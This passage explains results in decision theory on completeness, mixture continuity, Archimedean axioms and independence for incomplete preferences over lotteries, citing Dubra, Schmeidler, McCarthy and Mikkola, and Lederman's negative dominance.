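For complete preferences, these closed and open conditions are equivalent. In *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, Dubra (2010) proves that if a transitive preference satisfies independence and strictly ranks at least one pair, then any two of completeness, mixture continuity and an Archimedean axiom imply the third. An incomplete preference of this kind therefore cannot satisfy both mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom. Dubra's Archimedean axiom is stronger than the usual one. It requires that if p is better than q, then mixing p with a small enough weight on any r gives a lottery that is still better than q, even if the person cannot compare r with q.

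The person with two requirements satisfies mixture continuity and so must violate this axiom. They prefer a sure $40 to a 40% chance of $100, but mixing the $40 with any chance of getting nothing brings the average payout below $40.

Dubra first shows that, under independence, mixture continuity makes the sets of weakly better and weakly worse lotteries closed, and the Archimedean axiom makes the sets of strictly better and strictly worse lotteries open. He then applies David Schmeidler's 1971 theorem that such a preference must be complete. We can prove the theorem by contradiction, starting with two lotteries z and w that the person cannot compare.

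1. A lottery that is at most as good as both z and w must be worse than both, since if it were as good as one, the person could compare the two. The lotteries worse than both therefore form a set that is both closed and open. A connected set such as the triangle has no such subsets except the empty set and itself, and z is not worse than itself. So no lottery is worse than both, and by the same argument none is better than both.
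2. Take any x that is better than some y. The lotteries that are better than y or worse than x also form a closed and open set, and it contains x, so it contains every lottery.
3. By step 1, z and w cannot both be better than y or both worse than x. So one of them, say z, is better than y, and w is not. Applying step 2 to z and y shows that w is better than y or worse than z. It is not better than y, so it is worse than z, which contradicts the assumption that the person cannot compare them.

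Schmeidler's theorem derives completeness without using independence, so it also gives a local-to-global theorem that does not assume completeness. Suppose a transitive preference strictly ranks at least one pair and satisfies neighbourhood independence. If, for every lottery, the sets of weakly better and weakly worse lotteries are closed and the sets of strictly better and strictly worse lotteries are open, then the preference is complete and satisfies independence everywhere. The person who compares two chances of winning only when they are at least 0.5 apart satisfies the closedness condition but not the openness condition, because they prefer a 50% chance to none but do not prefer any chance below 50% to none.

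*Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity* (Karni and Safra, 2015) shows that Dubra's result still holds when betweenness replaces independence, so weakening the axiom this way does not avoid the problem.

The usual Archimedean axiom is slightly more permissive. Suppose someone can compare two lotteries only if they give the same chance of $40, and then prefers the one with the larger chance of $100. This preference satisfies independence, mixture continuity and the usual Archimedean axiom, but not completeness. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, prove that every such preference divides the lotteries into groups, and that two lotteries are comparable exactly when they are in the same group. If the person considers one lottery at least as good as all the others, there is only one group, so the preference is complete.

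McCarthy and Mikkola regard this as an impossibility result. Both continuity conditions rule out infinitely small differences in value, and neither seems clearly more plausible than the other, but together they imply completeness, which many theorists reject. It seems more natural to give up one of the conditions than to treat the result as a new argument for completeness, since someone who finds two options hard to compare can usually imagine a third that is better than both. The choice between the conditions therefore matters more than the label "technical" suggests.

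### Independence without completeness or continuity

McCarthy and colleagues also drop both assumptions. They prove that a transitive preference satisfying independence ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when all its complete extensions that satisfy independence do. Each of those extensions has a list of utilities like Hausner's. With finitely many prizes, a transitive preference that satisfies independence in full can take the following forms.

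| | With mixture continuity | Without continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | One expected utility function | A list of expected utility functions, compared in order |
| Incomplete | A set of expected utility functions that must all agree | A set of such lists that must all agree |

Every transitive preference can be represented by sets of ordered lists of numbers. If the preference also satisfies independence, the numbers can be chosen to be linear in the probabilities.

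Some critics think independence itself becomes doubtful without completeness. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. They cannot compare keeping what they have with gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or with losing two apples and gaining four oranges. A fair coin flip between these trades gives an average gain of one apple and one orange. If one utility function counts apples and another counts oranges, the flip has higher expected utility on both, so the consumer prefers it to keeping what they have. But whichever way the coin lands, they get a trade they do not prefer to keeping what they have.

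This violates Lederman's principle of negative dominance, under which one lottery can be better than another only if some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second. He proves that the principle conflicts with independence when incomplete preferences are rich enough, and he develops a consistent theory that keeps the principle and gives up independence. The conflict requires prizes that the person cannot compare. If they can rank all the prizes, as with amounts of money, and no prize in the first lottery is better than any prize in the second, then no utility function in the representation gives the first lottery a higher expected utility. The preference then satisfies both negative dominance and independence, even if it leaves many lotteries unranked.
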